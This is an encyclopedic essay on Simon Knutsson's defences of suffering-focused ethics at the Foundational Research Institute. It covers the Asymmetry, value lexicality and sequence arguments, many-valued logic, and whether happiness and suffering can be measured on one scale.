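# Simon Knutsson's defences of suffering-focused ethics at the Foundational Research Institute

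## Knutsson's essays, the institute and the writers around him

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. In most of them, other things matter too. In traditional utilitarianism, by contrast, happiness and suffering count equally, and the right act is the one that leads to the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson wrote several short essays on suffering-focused views between 2015 and 2017, and he worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group that studied how to reduce future suffering. Three other writers took up the same questions: Brian Tomasik, who helped start the institute; Lukas Gloor, who wrote for it; and the Danish author Magnus Vinding.

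### The institute and the essays

FRI began in July 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll that month to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, and he left his job at Microsoft in October to do research. The group focused mainly on what it called s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its concern included animals and possible digital minds as well as humans, according to LessWrong's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. In March 2020 FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk, explaining that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for what the group did (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

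Before joining FRI, Knutsson was an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell and chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators. Knutsson (2019) doesn't say when he started at the institute, but he dates the end to 29 July 2019, when he proposed that FRI take him off its website, which it did. He was objecting to guidelines that FRI and its parent foundation had written for authors. By his account, the guidelines discouraged people from promoting the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good.

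At least one of Knutsson's essays, *Measuring happiness and suffering* (2016), appeared on FRI's website. Four others very probably did too: *The 'Asymmetry' and extinction thought experiments* (2015), *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?* (2016), *What is the difference between weak negative and non-negative ethical views?* (2016) and *Value lexicality* (2016). All five are listed together on Knutsson's own site, directly above posts from November and December 2019, which suggests that he moved them there as a group after he left FRI. *The Seriousness of Suffering: Supplement* (2015) and *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2016) are not in that group and seem to have appeared only on his own site.

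| Essay | First written | Last revised | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Asymmetry" | 29 June 2015 | 23 May 2016 | Do stories about human extinction refute the view that new happy lives add no value? |
| Seriousness of Suffering | August 2015 | March 2018 (minor change in 2020) | How bad does suffering actually get? |
| Empty World | 11 April 2016 | 4 May 2020 | How could a world with nobody in it be better than an inhabited one? |
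| Measuring | 16 May 2016 | 1 August 2018 | Can anyone add up happiness and suffering across individuals? |
| Weak negative views | 10 June 2016 | – | What does it mean to give suffering more weight than happiness? |
| Thoughts on Ord | 14 June 2016 | July 2018 (source added in 2022) | Do the philosopher Toby Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism succeed? |
| Value lexicality | 22 November 2016 | – | Are some bads worse than any amount of a lesser bad, or too bad for any good to make up for? |

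Knutsson also wrote a one-paragraph case for suffering-focused ethics in 2016 and a 2017 reply to Carl Shulman on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. The current, revised version of the measurement essay dates from August 2018, so some of its views may be two years newer than its first date suggests.

### What the terms mean

Knutsson uses "happiness" to mean roughly feeling good and "suffering" to mean roughly feeling bad. Vinding's definition in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) is a little stricter. It counts only a person's overall state of feeling at a given moment, so someone who enjoys a walk despite a sore foot is not suffering at all.

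A suffering-focused view need not be utilitarian. It can be a prohibition that doesn't require adding up good and bad. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) give the example of the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who holds that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if someone else must die or suffer unbearably as a result.

Strong negative utilitarianism is the view that only reducing suffering counts morally. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, argued that a strong negative utilitarian should prefer no world at all to a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. He thought this absurd. Weak negative utilitarianism also counts happiness, but is said to give suffering more weight. Someone who holds it could accept the world with the toothache, yet refuse to make one person miserable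 to make another equally happy. Tomasik reserves the similar label "negative-leaning utilitarianism" for views that give suffering vastly more weight, whereas for Knutsson any extra weight is enough.

### Making people happy and making happy people

FRI stated its general outlook in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), which Vinding cites under the names of Gloor and Adriano Mannino. Gloor sets out four intuitions rather than a theory. Any one of them could lead a reader to put suffering first, though he allows that some of them will not appeal to some readers. The intuitions are that making people happy matters more than making happy people, that nothing can counterbalance suffering at the level of torture, that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, and that values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns.

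The first comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Gloor tests it with a case he calls "two planets". One planet is empty, and on the other 1,000 beings lead miserable lives. A traveller has time for only one trip, either to the empty planet to bring a million happy beings into existence, or to the inhabited one to give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Many people would go to the 1,000, even though the other trip would create a thousand times as many happy beings.

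By itself, that might only show that people care more about those who already exist. So Gloor adds a second comparison. He thinks most people would rather see 1,000 existing beings go from happy to miserable than see them stay happy if that meant creating a million new miserable beings. In this case, people give full weight to beings who do not yet exist. Together, the two judgments suggest that we weigh possible suffering like actual suffering but discount possible happiness.

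Someone can accept both verdicts and still reject the principle. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If they give strong enough priority to the badly off, they will also fly to the 1,000, and they can still think it good to create happy people. Gloor also concedes in his notes that neutrality about new lives has odd results. If adding a very happy child and adding a fairly happy one are both neutral, it is hard to explain why the first would be better.

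In 2015 Knutsson defended a closely related view, which population ethicists call the Asymmetry. It says that adding lives that are bad overall makes an outcome worse, but adding lives that are good overall does not make it better. The population ethicist Nils Holtug objected with what he called the Problem of Extinction. He imagined the last few people on earth, who can repopulate it or have no children and will be equally happy either way. Of the billions who might follow them, perhaps one in every 100,000 would be miserable and the rest would be happy. Since the happy lives would add nothing to the value of the outcome and the miserable ones would reduce it, the Asymmetry implies that extinction would be better, which Holtug found very hard to believe.

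Knutsson, building on a reply by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, answers that the case tests too many things at once. Holtug assumes welfarism, on which the value of an outcome depends only on how well individuals fare. The survival of a species, a language or a body of art then has no value of its own, yet these are the things a reader imagines losing when humanity ends. A reader who recoils from extinction may think that happy lives add value, which would count against the Asymmetry. Or the reader may think that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, which counts only against welfarism. Knutsson points out that many environmentalists want a species to survive without believing that each additional member makes the world better.

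He then looks for cleaner cases. In one taken from Meacham, a deity chooses between two worlds, both full of well-off people whose descendants will go on indefinitely. One world also contains two extra people, one as well off as you like and the other with a life just short of being worth living. Asymmetric theories such as Meacham's imply that the deity should leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer finds that counterintuitive. Knutsson adds two cases of his own in which humanity dies out whatever happens. In "Extinction Sooner or Later", the last 100 people can either stop having children now or have descendants who choose to stop ten generations later, with good lives throughout. Since a reader might still care about how long a species or a tradition lasts, "Extinction of Fewer or More" fixes the date of extinction and varies only the population until then, which is either 100 or 200.

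This works as a defence, I think it is fair to say of Knutsson's aim, only in a limited sense:

 it removes one objection and gives nobody a new reason to accept the Asymmetry. A reader who thinks that 200 good lives are better than 100 now has a cleaner objection than Holtug's. Knutsson's own two cases also contain no miserable lives, so they leave out half of what troubled Holtug. He does suggest a version that would put it back, in which Meacham's deity adds 100,000 well-off people along with a single person whose life is not worth living. He does not report whether he would still want the deity to hold back.

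Knutsson's standard for a fair test also raises a problem for "Two planets", an ally's comparison of rescuing existing beings with creating new ones. Someone could reach its verdict from a duty to help those in distress, without holding any view about the value of new lives. Gloor, Tomasik and Vinding all commented on drafts of the Asymmetry essay.

### Torture, contentment and diminishing returns

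Gloor supports the claim about torture mainly by asking whether readers would accept a week of the worst torture in return for forty years of bliss. The claim that happiness is the absence of suffering goes back to Buddhism and Epicurus. On this account, which Gloor calls tranquilism, people seek pleasure largely because they would otherwise crave it. Craving is itself a mild form of suffering, and a mind without cravings lacks nothing, however quiet it may be.

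Gloor's test case is a temple in which 1,000 Buddhist monks sit in flawless contentment. The temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all, and nobody can prevent it. You can press a button to release a gas that would give the monks extreme euphoria with no side effects. Pressing the button seems nice but hardly urgent, and Gloor doubts that it would ever be right to do this rather than relieve some mild suffering elsewhere. In the reverse case, he argues, nobody would say that it makes little difference whether 1,000 people in mild pain end up in extreme agony.

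Gloor anticipates some of the ways in which the case could mislead. To address the worry about drugging people without their consent, he allows that the gas could escape by accident. He also grants that taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might look worse than withholding it, though he thinks they would still be perfectly fine in meditation. The monks' starting point is a harder problem. He describes it as "neutral" or as merely not maximally positive, depending on how one regards meditation. If deep meditation is already among the best experiences there are, a traditional utilitarian can agree that euphoria adds little, while the move from mild pain to agony is a much larger change. For the two changes to be similar in size, the monks would have to begin near zero, and then describing their state as "flawless contentment" already favours tranquilism.

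Gloor adapts Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion to argue that adding happy lives has diminishing returns. In this version, ten billion people live at the peak of happiness and never suffer. Someone could multiply their number by a billion, but everyone's life would then contain considerable suffering, some of it intense, while remaining worth living on the whole. Most people would probably keep the smaller civilisation. Yet many of them would welcome doubling it if every life stayed perfect, so they seem to value extra happy lives, but less and less as the numbers grow. Extra lives of misery, by contrast, seem equally bad however many there already are.

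This fits poorly with Narveson's slogan, which implies that extra happy lives have no value that could diminish. Gloor accepts this tension because he thinks that values need not reduce to a few elegant principles, and that choosing them comes down to finding "the intuitions and guiding principles we care about the most".

### How the four writers argue

Vinding credits Tomasik with coining the term "suffering-focused ethics". Tomasik's page "On the Seriousness of Suffering" links to depictions of real human and animal suffering, because he thinks the general words can come to feel abstract. Knutsson thought the page was too mild, and he compiled worse cases in his supplement, with a warning that he had not checked the facts. He wrote that for a long time he had not understood how bad suffering could be. Such material can correct ignorance, but it cannot settle how much happiness, if any,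 would make up for the suffering it depicts.

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, and he says he gave almost no thought then to how bad suffering can get. His 2020 book gathers the arguments for suffering-focused ethics and answers objections, and its second half covers what to do in practice. In one argument, he points out that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant an hour of torture for someone else. But refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture leaves the world in practically the same state as accepting the money would. Vinding infers that people underrate their duty to prevent extreme suffering. Anyone who sees a deep moral difference between doing harm and allowing it will reject that inference. He also asks whether very happy lives for 99.999999 per cent of a future population of 10³² could justify extreme suffering for the rest, who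 would still number 10²⁴.

One chapter of the book argues for minimising extreme suffering on moral realist grounds. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so such an argument, if it succeeded, would apply even to people who share none of Gloor's intuitions. Vinding has continued the debate since, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes his replies to several academic critics.

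Knutsson works much more like an academic value theorist, someone who studies what is good or bad and how goods and bads compare. He examines what other people's brief claims would have to mean. When Gloor writes that nothing can counterbalance torture, Knutsson distinguishes the idea that any amount of a terrible bad is worse than any amount of a lesser one from the weaker idea that some amount of the terrible bad is worse than any amount of the lesser one. When people argue about whether the future will hold more happiness than suffering, he asks what sort of scale would let them add up the two. This approach exposes weak objections well, as Holtug's case shows, but it gives fewer positive reasons, and at some important points Knutsson reports only that he finds a view plausible.

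Knutsson and Vinding wrote their introduction together in August 2024. They say they are explaining why they find suffering-focused views reasonable, not giving a full defence. They write that severe suffering matters so much partly because it feels horrible and partly because the victim does not consent to it, or is in no condition to. They also point to urgency, since starvation is an emergency and nobody uses that word when a person with a trouble-free life misses out on a more intense pleasure. Failing to create a happy being leaves no victim, which gives the Asymmetry a rationale that the 2015 essay had not tried to provide.

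They then turn to a more radical idea, that nothing has positive value for its own sake, which Knutsson (2023) had already endorsed in *My moral view*. On this view, a life can at best be flawless, and excitement and gladness exist but are not a positive counterpart to suffering. The two authors call the idea controversial and do not base their case on it. To convey its appeal, they ask the reader to picture empty space, which they see as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". A traditional utilitarian will see room there for happy lives, and the introduction offers little to change their mind.

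## Whether extreme suffering can be outweighed by happiness

Anyone who weighs extreme suffering against happiness needs some idea of how bad suffering gets, and Tomasik thinks people underestimate it. In Reducing Suffering's *On the Seriousness of Suffering*, he argues that minor pains come to mind easily because we have them all the time. Few of us have felt anything like the pain of severe burning, he adds, and we tend to forget how bad our own worst pains were. He would rather be depressed for months or years than burn for one minute.

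In his supplement to that page, Knutsson (2015) argues more mildly that learning about extreme suffering can help someone decide how much priority to give to reducing it. He doesn't accuse other people of getting their priorities wrong. His examples include killings, torture and experiments on captives, mostly from unvetted online videos and articles. He also lists academic work on wartime sexual violence and on drug cartels.

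Knutsson thinks the most important thing about torture is how unpleasant the victim's whole experience is, although people sometimes describe torture by the damage it does to the body. Someone who pictures only the injury will underestimate the suffering, because fear, shame, disgust and terror for one's family can add to the pain, and drugs can intensify the pain without adding to the injury. He cites Edward Peters, who wrote in 1985 that late twentieth-century torture caused far more intense pain than earlier methods, partly because medical staff helped to block the body's natural pain relief.

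In 2025 the psychiatrist Brent Kious, in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, denied that feelings like fear and shame carry much moral weight of their own. He discusses distress, meaning negative emotions about a threat to something a person cares about, and argues that it mainly serves to indicate how much that thing matters. In one of his cases, a robber threatens and beats two people, one of whom is briefly terrified while the other stays calm. Kious thinks the robber has wronged them equally. In another, two patients with identical heart attacks need the only treatment room, and he thinks the frightened one has no stronger claim to it than the calm one.

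Neither case involves anything close to torture. The robbery victim's terror soon passes, and the patients may die, which leaves little room for other considerations to matter. Kious also accepts that it would be clearly wrong to use a hidden device to fill a passer-by with overwhelming terror, and he attributes the extra wrong to the distress itself. Since he sets painful sensations aside, his argument applies more to the fear and shame in Knutsson's description than to the pain.

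Tomasik's explanation can also count against collections like his and Knutsson's. If people misjudge because minor pains come to mind too easily, an hour spent on the worst cases on record could skew their judgement the other way. Nobody pairs these pages with equally vivid accounts of the best moments in people's lives. Viewers also react to the cruelty, and an illness might hurt as much without provoking the same outrage. The cases don't show how common such suffering is either, but that doesn't matter to whether happiness could ever make up for the worst suffering. Seeing the cases does help with that question, because someone who says yes without knowing what the suffering is like is judging with too little information. It seems sensible to look at the material, let the shock wear off, and then decide.

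### A week of torture for forty years of bliss

Gloor asks readers to choose between two futures. In one, you die painlessly now. In the other, you undergo the worst possible torture for a week, then spend forty blissful years in a perfect virtual reality before dying painlessly. Both options mean leaving your family and your life's work behind, so neither is a reason to accept the torture. The virtual world would feel real, and you would have no disturbing memories of the torture. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Gloor writes that refusing the torture suggests that, at least for some people, even much larger amounts of happiness cannot counterbalance it.

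Forty years is about 2,090 weeks, so a person who refuses may think only that a week of torture is more than 2,090 times as bad as a week of bliss is good. That person might accept if the bliss lasted for 4,000 years. Some people will also refuse because they see little value in a life spent inside a machine, however pleasant.

Others would accept, and Gloor asks them why. If they want novelty or adventure, the happiness itself may not be what makes the torture worthwhile to them. He adds that people's answers depend on when they are asked. During the week of torture, almost anyone would want to call off the deal. After some years of bliss, the same person might think it was worth it, and a second week of torture might change their mind again. Gloor sees no neutral moment at which to decide.

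He then argues that a trade that makes sense within one life may not make sense between lives. On a hot beach, you might gladly walk barefoot over burning sand for a swim. Now suppose you control a computer that can create conscious experiences. You could use a tenth of its power to create painful moments on hot sand and the rest to create happy moments in the sea, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that this would be worth doing, because no one who felt the pain would get to swim.

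This is a good reply to someone who would accept the torture and wants to apply the same trade-off to everyone else. But it applies equally to someone who would refuse. If choices about one's own life are a poor guide to trade-offs between people, a refusal to be tortured doesn't show that the torture of one person outweighs the bliss of others. Gloor concedes in a note that there are general philosophical challenges for views on which nothing can compensate for suffering beyond a certain threshold. Knutsson took up those challenges three months after Gloor's essay first appeared.

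### Three kinds of lexicality

Value lexicality is the idea that some amount of one good or bad matters more than any amount of another. Knutsson (2016) separates three kinds. Lexicality between goods goes back at least to the eighteenth century, and a well-known example is the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. Lexicality between bads would make torture worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Lexicality of bads over goods would mean that no amount of some good can counterbalance torture, and this is the kind that leads to a suffering-focused ethic.

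The view that extreme suffering cannot be counterbalanced can be restricted to certain goods or apply to all of them. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld holds a restricted form, that the lifelong bliss of any number of people cannot counterbalance the lifelong torture of one, which leaves open whether some other good could. The unrestricted form says that no good could. Knutsson finds both plausible. He has not seen any philosopher defend the reverse view, that some good is so great that it would make an outcome good whatever bads came with it. The closest he knows of is a remark by John Hick about the Christian claim that the Kingdom of God outweighs all finite evils.

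Strong lexicality is the view that any amount of torture is worse than any amount of discomfort. Weak lexicality is the view that some amount of torture, possibly very large, is worse than any amount of discomfort. Someone who holds the weak view might think that many minor pains can outweigh one person's torture, but that nothing could outweigh the suffering in all the world's war zones and torture chambers.

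Knutsson shows that lexicality is compatible with adding up value, contrary to what some people suspect, though he has his own doubts about such sums. If one bad is strongly lexically worse than another, each outcome can be written as a pair of numbers, with the graver bad first. Two instances of the graver bad and four of the lesser make (−2, −4), while one of the graver and five of the lesser make (−1, −5). Both outcomes contain six bads, but (−2, −4) is worse because −2 is lower than −1. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, so (−1, −5) is worse than (−1, −4). The pairs add up in the normal way, so (−2, −4) plus (−1, −5) gives (−3, −9).

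Critics such as Alastair Norcross and John Broome doubt that anyone's intuitions about enormous numbers are reliable. Derek Parfit replied that we can understand the belief that no number of lives of one kind would be better than a certain population of another kind, even if we can't properly imagine the numbers. The critics' worry resembles Tomasik's about pain. If we should correct for our failure to imagine the worst suffering, we should also correct for our failure to imagine a trillion headaches, which would have the opposite effect on how we weigh one against the other.

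### The sequence argument

A more precise objection starts from a sequence of bads, b₁ to bₙ, each slightly milder than the one before, perhaps from torture to mild discomfort. Gustaf Arrhenius gave a version for goods in 2005, which Knutsson restates for bads. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) gives a full proof, which assumes completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two amounts of these bads, at least one is at least as bad as the other. Transitivity means that if one thing is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, the first is at least as bad as the third.

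1. Suppose that torture is weakly lexically worse than discomfort. Then some amount of b₁, call it m, is worse than any amount of bₙ.
2. Compare m of b₁ with its neighbour, b₂. If m of b₁ is worse than any amount of b₂, there is already a lexical break between two neighbours.
3. If not, there is some amount of b₂, call it k, that m of b₁ is not worse than. By completeness, k of b₂ is then at least as bad as m of b₁. Without completeness, it might be impossible to rank the two.
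4. By transitivity, k of b₂ is worse than any amount of bₙ. So b₂ is also weakly lexically worse than bₙ.
5. Repeat the comparison with b₂ and b₃, and so on. Since the line is finite, there must be a break between some pair of neighbours, if only the last pair.

The objector then says that no such break is believable, because it would mean that enough of one headache is worse than any amount of a slightly milder one. If that can't be true, torture isn't lexically worse than discomfort.

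The argument is about bads, but it also counts against many views about happiness. Suppose that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of mild discomfort, but no amount of happiness can outweigh a certain amount of torture. Then it seems that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as that torture, which is lexicality between bads.

The most direct reply is to accept the break. Arrhenius finds it implausible, but Wlodek Rabinowicz isn't worried by it, and Justin Klocksiem proposes placing it between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a skinned knee. The break may also be less dramatic than it sounds, because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, one good can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. They find this easier to believe when a good life has many different ingredients than when two pleasures differ only slightly in intensity.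 Suffering of gradually increasing intensity is much more like the case of the pleasures, so a threshold for suffering is harder to defend.

Other philosophers drop completeness. Step 3 then fails, and the argument shows only that some pair of neighbours differs by what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call minimal superiority. For bads, this means that there is some amount of the graver bad such that no amount of the milder one is worse. The two amounts might be impossible to rank. Knutsson thinks this is easier to accept, and it is, but it gives no guidance to anyone who has to choose between two amounts that can't be ranked.

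Erik Carlson objects that the argument begs the question, because assuming that neighbours differ only marginally in value already assumes that lexicality doesn't set in between them. Knutsson answers on Arrhenius's behalf that one could define the steps by small factual differences, such as slight drops in intensity, though he doesn't think this would save the argument. A defender of the threshold would at least then have to explain why a tiny change in intensity makes such a large difference to value, perhaps by saying that the pain has become unbearable.

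Mozaffar Qizilbash appeals to vagueness. Serious illness may be lexically worse than non-serious illness, but because "serious" is a vague word, no illness need be lexically worse than a slightly milder one. This argument is incomplete as it stands, because the proof establishes only that there is a break somewhere, and it isn't enough to reply that nobody can locate it. Qizilbash needs to reject one of the premises or the ordinary logic of true and false.

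### Ord's discontinuity and a ceiling on happiness

The philosopher Toby Ord had made a related complaint in 2013, writing that anyone who thinks some suffering is beyond compensation must believe in "a very strange discontinuity". They would have to accept, he argued, that one suffering can be infinitely worse than another that is only slightly less intense, that one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that no amount of happiness could add a certain tiny amount of value to the world.

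Replying to Ord, Knutsson (2016) rejects the word "infinitely". A defender of the threshold need only say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things. An example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz supports this. The first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the last, so the totals always stay below 10, 6 and 4 respectively. A single unit of the best good, worth 5, is therefore better than any amount of the third, even though nothing in the example has infinite value.

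Knutsson also denies that a threshold has to be sharp. People can believe that some men are bald and others aren't without believing that losing a single hair makes a man bald. This is the same as Qizilbash's reply and has the same gap.

His last answer is that the value of happiness might have an upper limit. If it could never exceed one million units, enough happiness could still outweigh suffering worth 500,000 units, but no amount could outweigh suffering worth two million. This view doesn't require an abrupt change at any particular level of pain, or lexicality between bads.

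The ceiling has its own problems. If minor pains add up without limit, happiness can't compensate for two million pinpricks of one unit each either, so torture is no longer special in this respect. A defender could avoid this by also limiting the badness of pinpricks, but then the sequence argument applies again. And in a world where happiness has almost reached its ceiling, further happiness could not make up for even one more pinprick. This may be what Ord meant by his third possibility, which Knutsson says he finds hard to understand. Knutsson's later view that nothing has positive value needs no ceiling or threshold, because nothing could then make up for any suffering, however mild.

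### Vinding's sequence without a sharp break

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, builds on a proof by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to try to show that lexicality doesn't require any single dramatic step. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of seconds of a badly stubbed toe, but one second of torment is not. We can then order four items: one second of the stubbed toe, then one, two and three seconds of torment. The last is worse than any amount of the first. Yet enough of each item is at least as bad as the next, so strong lexicality never holds between adjacent items.

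He gives other versions. Perhaps enough extremely bad lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, because the badness of the mild ones levels off as their number grows. Or perhaps a long enough series of stubbed toes is worse than one method of torture, but not worse than three used together, because the combination is unbearable.

This answers critics who say that strong lexicality must appear somewhere between neighbours. It doesn't answer the five-step argument above, which concludes that there is a weak break. Vinding's example has a weak break at the first step, between a stubbed toe and torment, which are very different. An objector would fill that gap with many pains of intermediate intensity, and the proof would then put a weak break between two that are almost alike. The example of goods worth 5, 3 and 2 also has weak breaks, since two units of the best are worth 7.5, more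 than any amount of the second, and two units of the second are worth 4.5, more than any amount of the third.

Vinding's view also has an odd consequence. Suppose that 1,000 seconds of a stubbed toe are at least as bad as one second of torment, and that we replace three seconds of torment with stubbed toes at that rate, one second at a time. No replacement is an improvement by itself. But the result is 3,000 seconds of a stubbed toe, which on Vinding's assumption is less bad than three seconds of torment, so at least one replacement must have been an improvement. A person can accept this if one victim suffers all three seconds, because prolonged torment may be worse for that victim than the sum of its parts. It is harder to accept if three strangers suffer for a second each, a version that Vinding also allows.

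### Degrees of truth

As a doctoral student at Stockholm University, Knutsson returned to the sequence argument in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (2021). He asks what happens if a statement can be partly true. In many-valued logic, sentences have degrees of truth, typically from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). As a man loses his hair, for example, it gradually becomes truer that he is bald. Similarly, the claim that one pain is lexically worse than another might be truer of torture and discomfort than of any two neighbouring pains in the sequence.

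Whether this defeats the argument depends on how transitivity works when statements are only partly true. Suppose it is true to degree 0.9 that each bad in a series is at least as bad as the next. The table gives three rules for how true it must then be that the first is at least as bad as the last.

| Rule for combining two links | Minimum after two links of 0.9 | Minimum after ten links | What happens to the sequence argument |
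|---|---|---|---|
| At least as true as the less true link | 0.9 | 0.9 | Some neighbours are lexically apart to at least the same degree as torture and discomfort |
| At least the product of the two | 0.81 | 0.35 | It works if the claim about torture is completely true, but can fail if the claim is slightly less than true |
| At least the sum of the two, minus 1 | 0.8 | 0 | It can fail even if the claim about torture is completely true |

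Knutsson tests the first rule with two very different bads, A and B. It is a quarter true that 100 instances of A are at least as bad as 100 of B, and a quarter true that 100 of B are at least as bad as 101 of A. The rule then makes it at least a quarter true that 100 of A are at least as bad as 101 of A, which should be plainly false. The product rule makes the same statement at least one-sixteenth true. Neither result follows if the rules apply only to bads of different kinds. Even with that restriction, Knutsson doubts the first rule, because when two links are equally close to false, the conclusion might plausibly be even closer to false. He thinks the restricted product rule might be acceptable and gives the sequence argument its best chance.

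Knutsson calls his findings partly good and partly bad for lexicality, but says that the path to a convincing sequence argument "looks narrow". That conclusion depends on which rule is right, a question he mostly leaves for later work. He also leaves open whether some neighbouring pains must still be lexically apart to an uncomfortably high degree, even if that degree is lower than for torture and discomfort. In his example with three bads, it is true to degree 0.7 that the first is lexically worse than the last, and true to degree 0.5 that the first of each neighbouring pair is lexically worse than the second. Someone who finds a break between neighbours absurd may still object to one that is half true.

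## Whether happiness and suffering can be measured on one scale

Someone can believe that no happiness makes up for torture without adding up happiness and suffering, but many other claims depend on such sums, including claims about whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness or whether the future will be good on balance. In *Measuring happiness and suffering*, Knutsson (2016) doubts that there are facts about these questions, though people who argue about them usually assume there are.

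Knutsson separately asks whether definite amounts of happiness and suffering exist, whether we could know what they are, and whether anyone could measure them, even in principle. He doesn't believe that happiness and suffering come in quantities with enough structure for anyone to add them. If he is right, no amount of research on wild birds would reveal their net happiness, because no such quantity exists.

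### What a claim about net happiness requires

Suppose Ann is suffering while Ben, Chloe and Diana are happy. To say that the four have more happiness than suffering between them, we need a comparison such as "Ann's suffering is twice the size of each of the others' happiness". The total is then −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The figures can be rough, and the size of the unit doesn't matter, since doubling all four figures gives −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2, which is still positive. But doubling only the figure for suffering gives −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1. Unless something settles how much suffering is the same size as a given amount of happiness, anyone can make the total positive or negative by changing the unit for suffering.

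The sum also needs a true zero. The Celsius scale has equal steps, but its zero is only a convention. If the zero for happiness were a convention too, we could lower everyone's figure by one, and the total would become −3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −3. If we had only a ranking from worst off to best off, Ann's figure could just as well be −100.

So the claim requires what Knutsson calls an interpersonally additive ratio scale, which is a single scale with a zero and meaningful ratios, on which we can add up different people's amounts of happiness and suffering as we add up their weights. Some claims don't need a scale this strong. For example, if everyone in a group is suffering, the total is negative whatever the units.

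### Why Knutsson doubts that there is such a scale

Most economists reject this kind of measurement, and Knutsson quotes a textbook by Roger Miller: "Today, no one really believes that we can actually measure utils." Utils are units of utility, which economists usually define by what people prefer or choose. In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2020) traces economists' doubts to Lionel Robbins, who thought measuring the strength of feelings was impossible and unnecessary for economics. Economists' lack of interest in amounts of feeling is weak evidence that feelings don't come in amounts.

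Knutsson also gives his own reasons for thinking that happiness and suffering may be too different to share a scale. He compares them with having close friends, which some philosophers consider good for a person in itself, and being deceived, which some consider bad in itself. It hardly makes sense to say that someone has five times as much friendship as deception. Similarly, one pain could be twice as great as another, and one pleasure twice as great as another, even if no pleasure is twice as great as any pain.

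Measuring preferences instead of feelings doesn't help much. We might judge the strength of one person's preferences by what she would choose, but no single self lives through several people's lives and chooses between them.

Knutsson gives most weight to an argument that Hurka attributes to an imagined objector. The objector argues that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good, and that no separate psychological fact makes it true. A dispute between Vinding and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows how easy it is to confuse intensity with value. Gustafsson was defending classical utilitarianism against a case that sets tiny pleasures against pinpricks. In a passage quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, he writes that pleasures of corresponding intensity should outweigh the pinpricks, and that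 readers who disagree may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. On that approach, nobody could discover that pleasures of corresponding intensity fail to outweigh a pain, because any failure would show that the pleasures were too weak. Vinding finds Gustafsson's response unsatisfactory.

A moral realist can agree with Hurka's objector and still think that happiness can exceed suffering. Parfit, whom Knutsson quotes in a note, agrees that calling a pleasure greater than a pain is a normative claim. It means that we would have reason to choose both experiences rather than neither, as a climber might put up with intense cold for the view from a summit. But Parfit thinks such claims can often be true, though imprecise. In his view, it could be a normative truth that the past contained more happiness than suffering. Knutsson's argument works better against people who think the balance is an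 ordinary fact about the world, like the number of birds in a forest.

### Three approaches to measurement

A realist about measurement thinks that pain comes in amounts whether or not anyone measures it, and that "twice as painful" is correct only if it matches those amounts. Knutsson doesn't believe that such amounts exist. He accepts that someone could propose a unit as a convention for making moral decisions, without claiming that it describes existing amounts, but he knows of no convention that he would want to use.

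Psychologists often take another approach, which Knutsson calls psychometric. They postulate something they cannot observe, such as anxiety, devise a measure for it, and check whether the results vary with behaviour and circumstances as expected. Knutsson accepts that this might even produce a ratio scale for happiness and suffering, but he objects that the correct measure, if there is one, might not behave as anyone expects.

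That would count against almost every attempt to measure something hidden, so it seems too strong. But a narrower problem remains. If a psychologist doubled every suffering score and left the happiness scores alone, everyone would keep the same place in the ranking, and a check on whether people with lower scores cry more often would give the same result. Yet the total for the group could change from positive to negative.

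### Counting the smallest noticeable steps

Anyone who believes in a common scale has to say what the unit is. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. Counting these increments over time and across people would give a total. He called the claim that these increments are equal "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that cases we can't tell apart are equally likely. He admitted that the increments are hard to pick out, but thought it enough that we can see more pleasure in one place and less in another. That may be enough to rank two pleasures, but not to calculate a total for Ann and her friends, which depends on how much larger her suffering is than their happiness.

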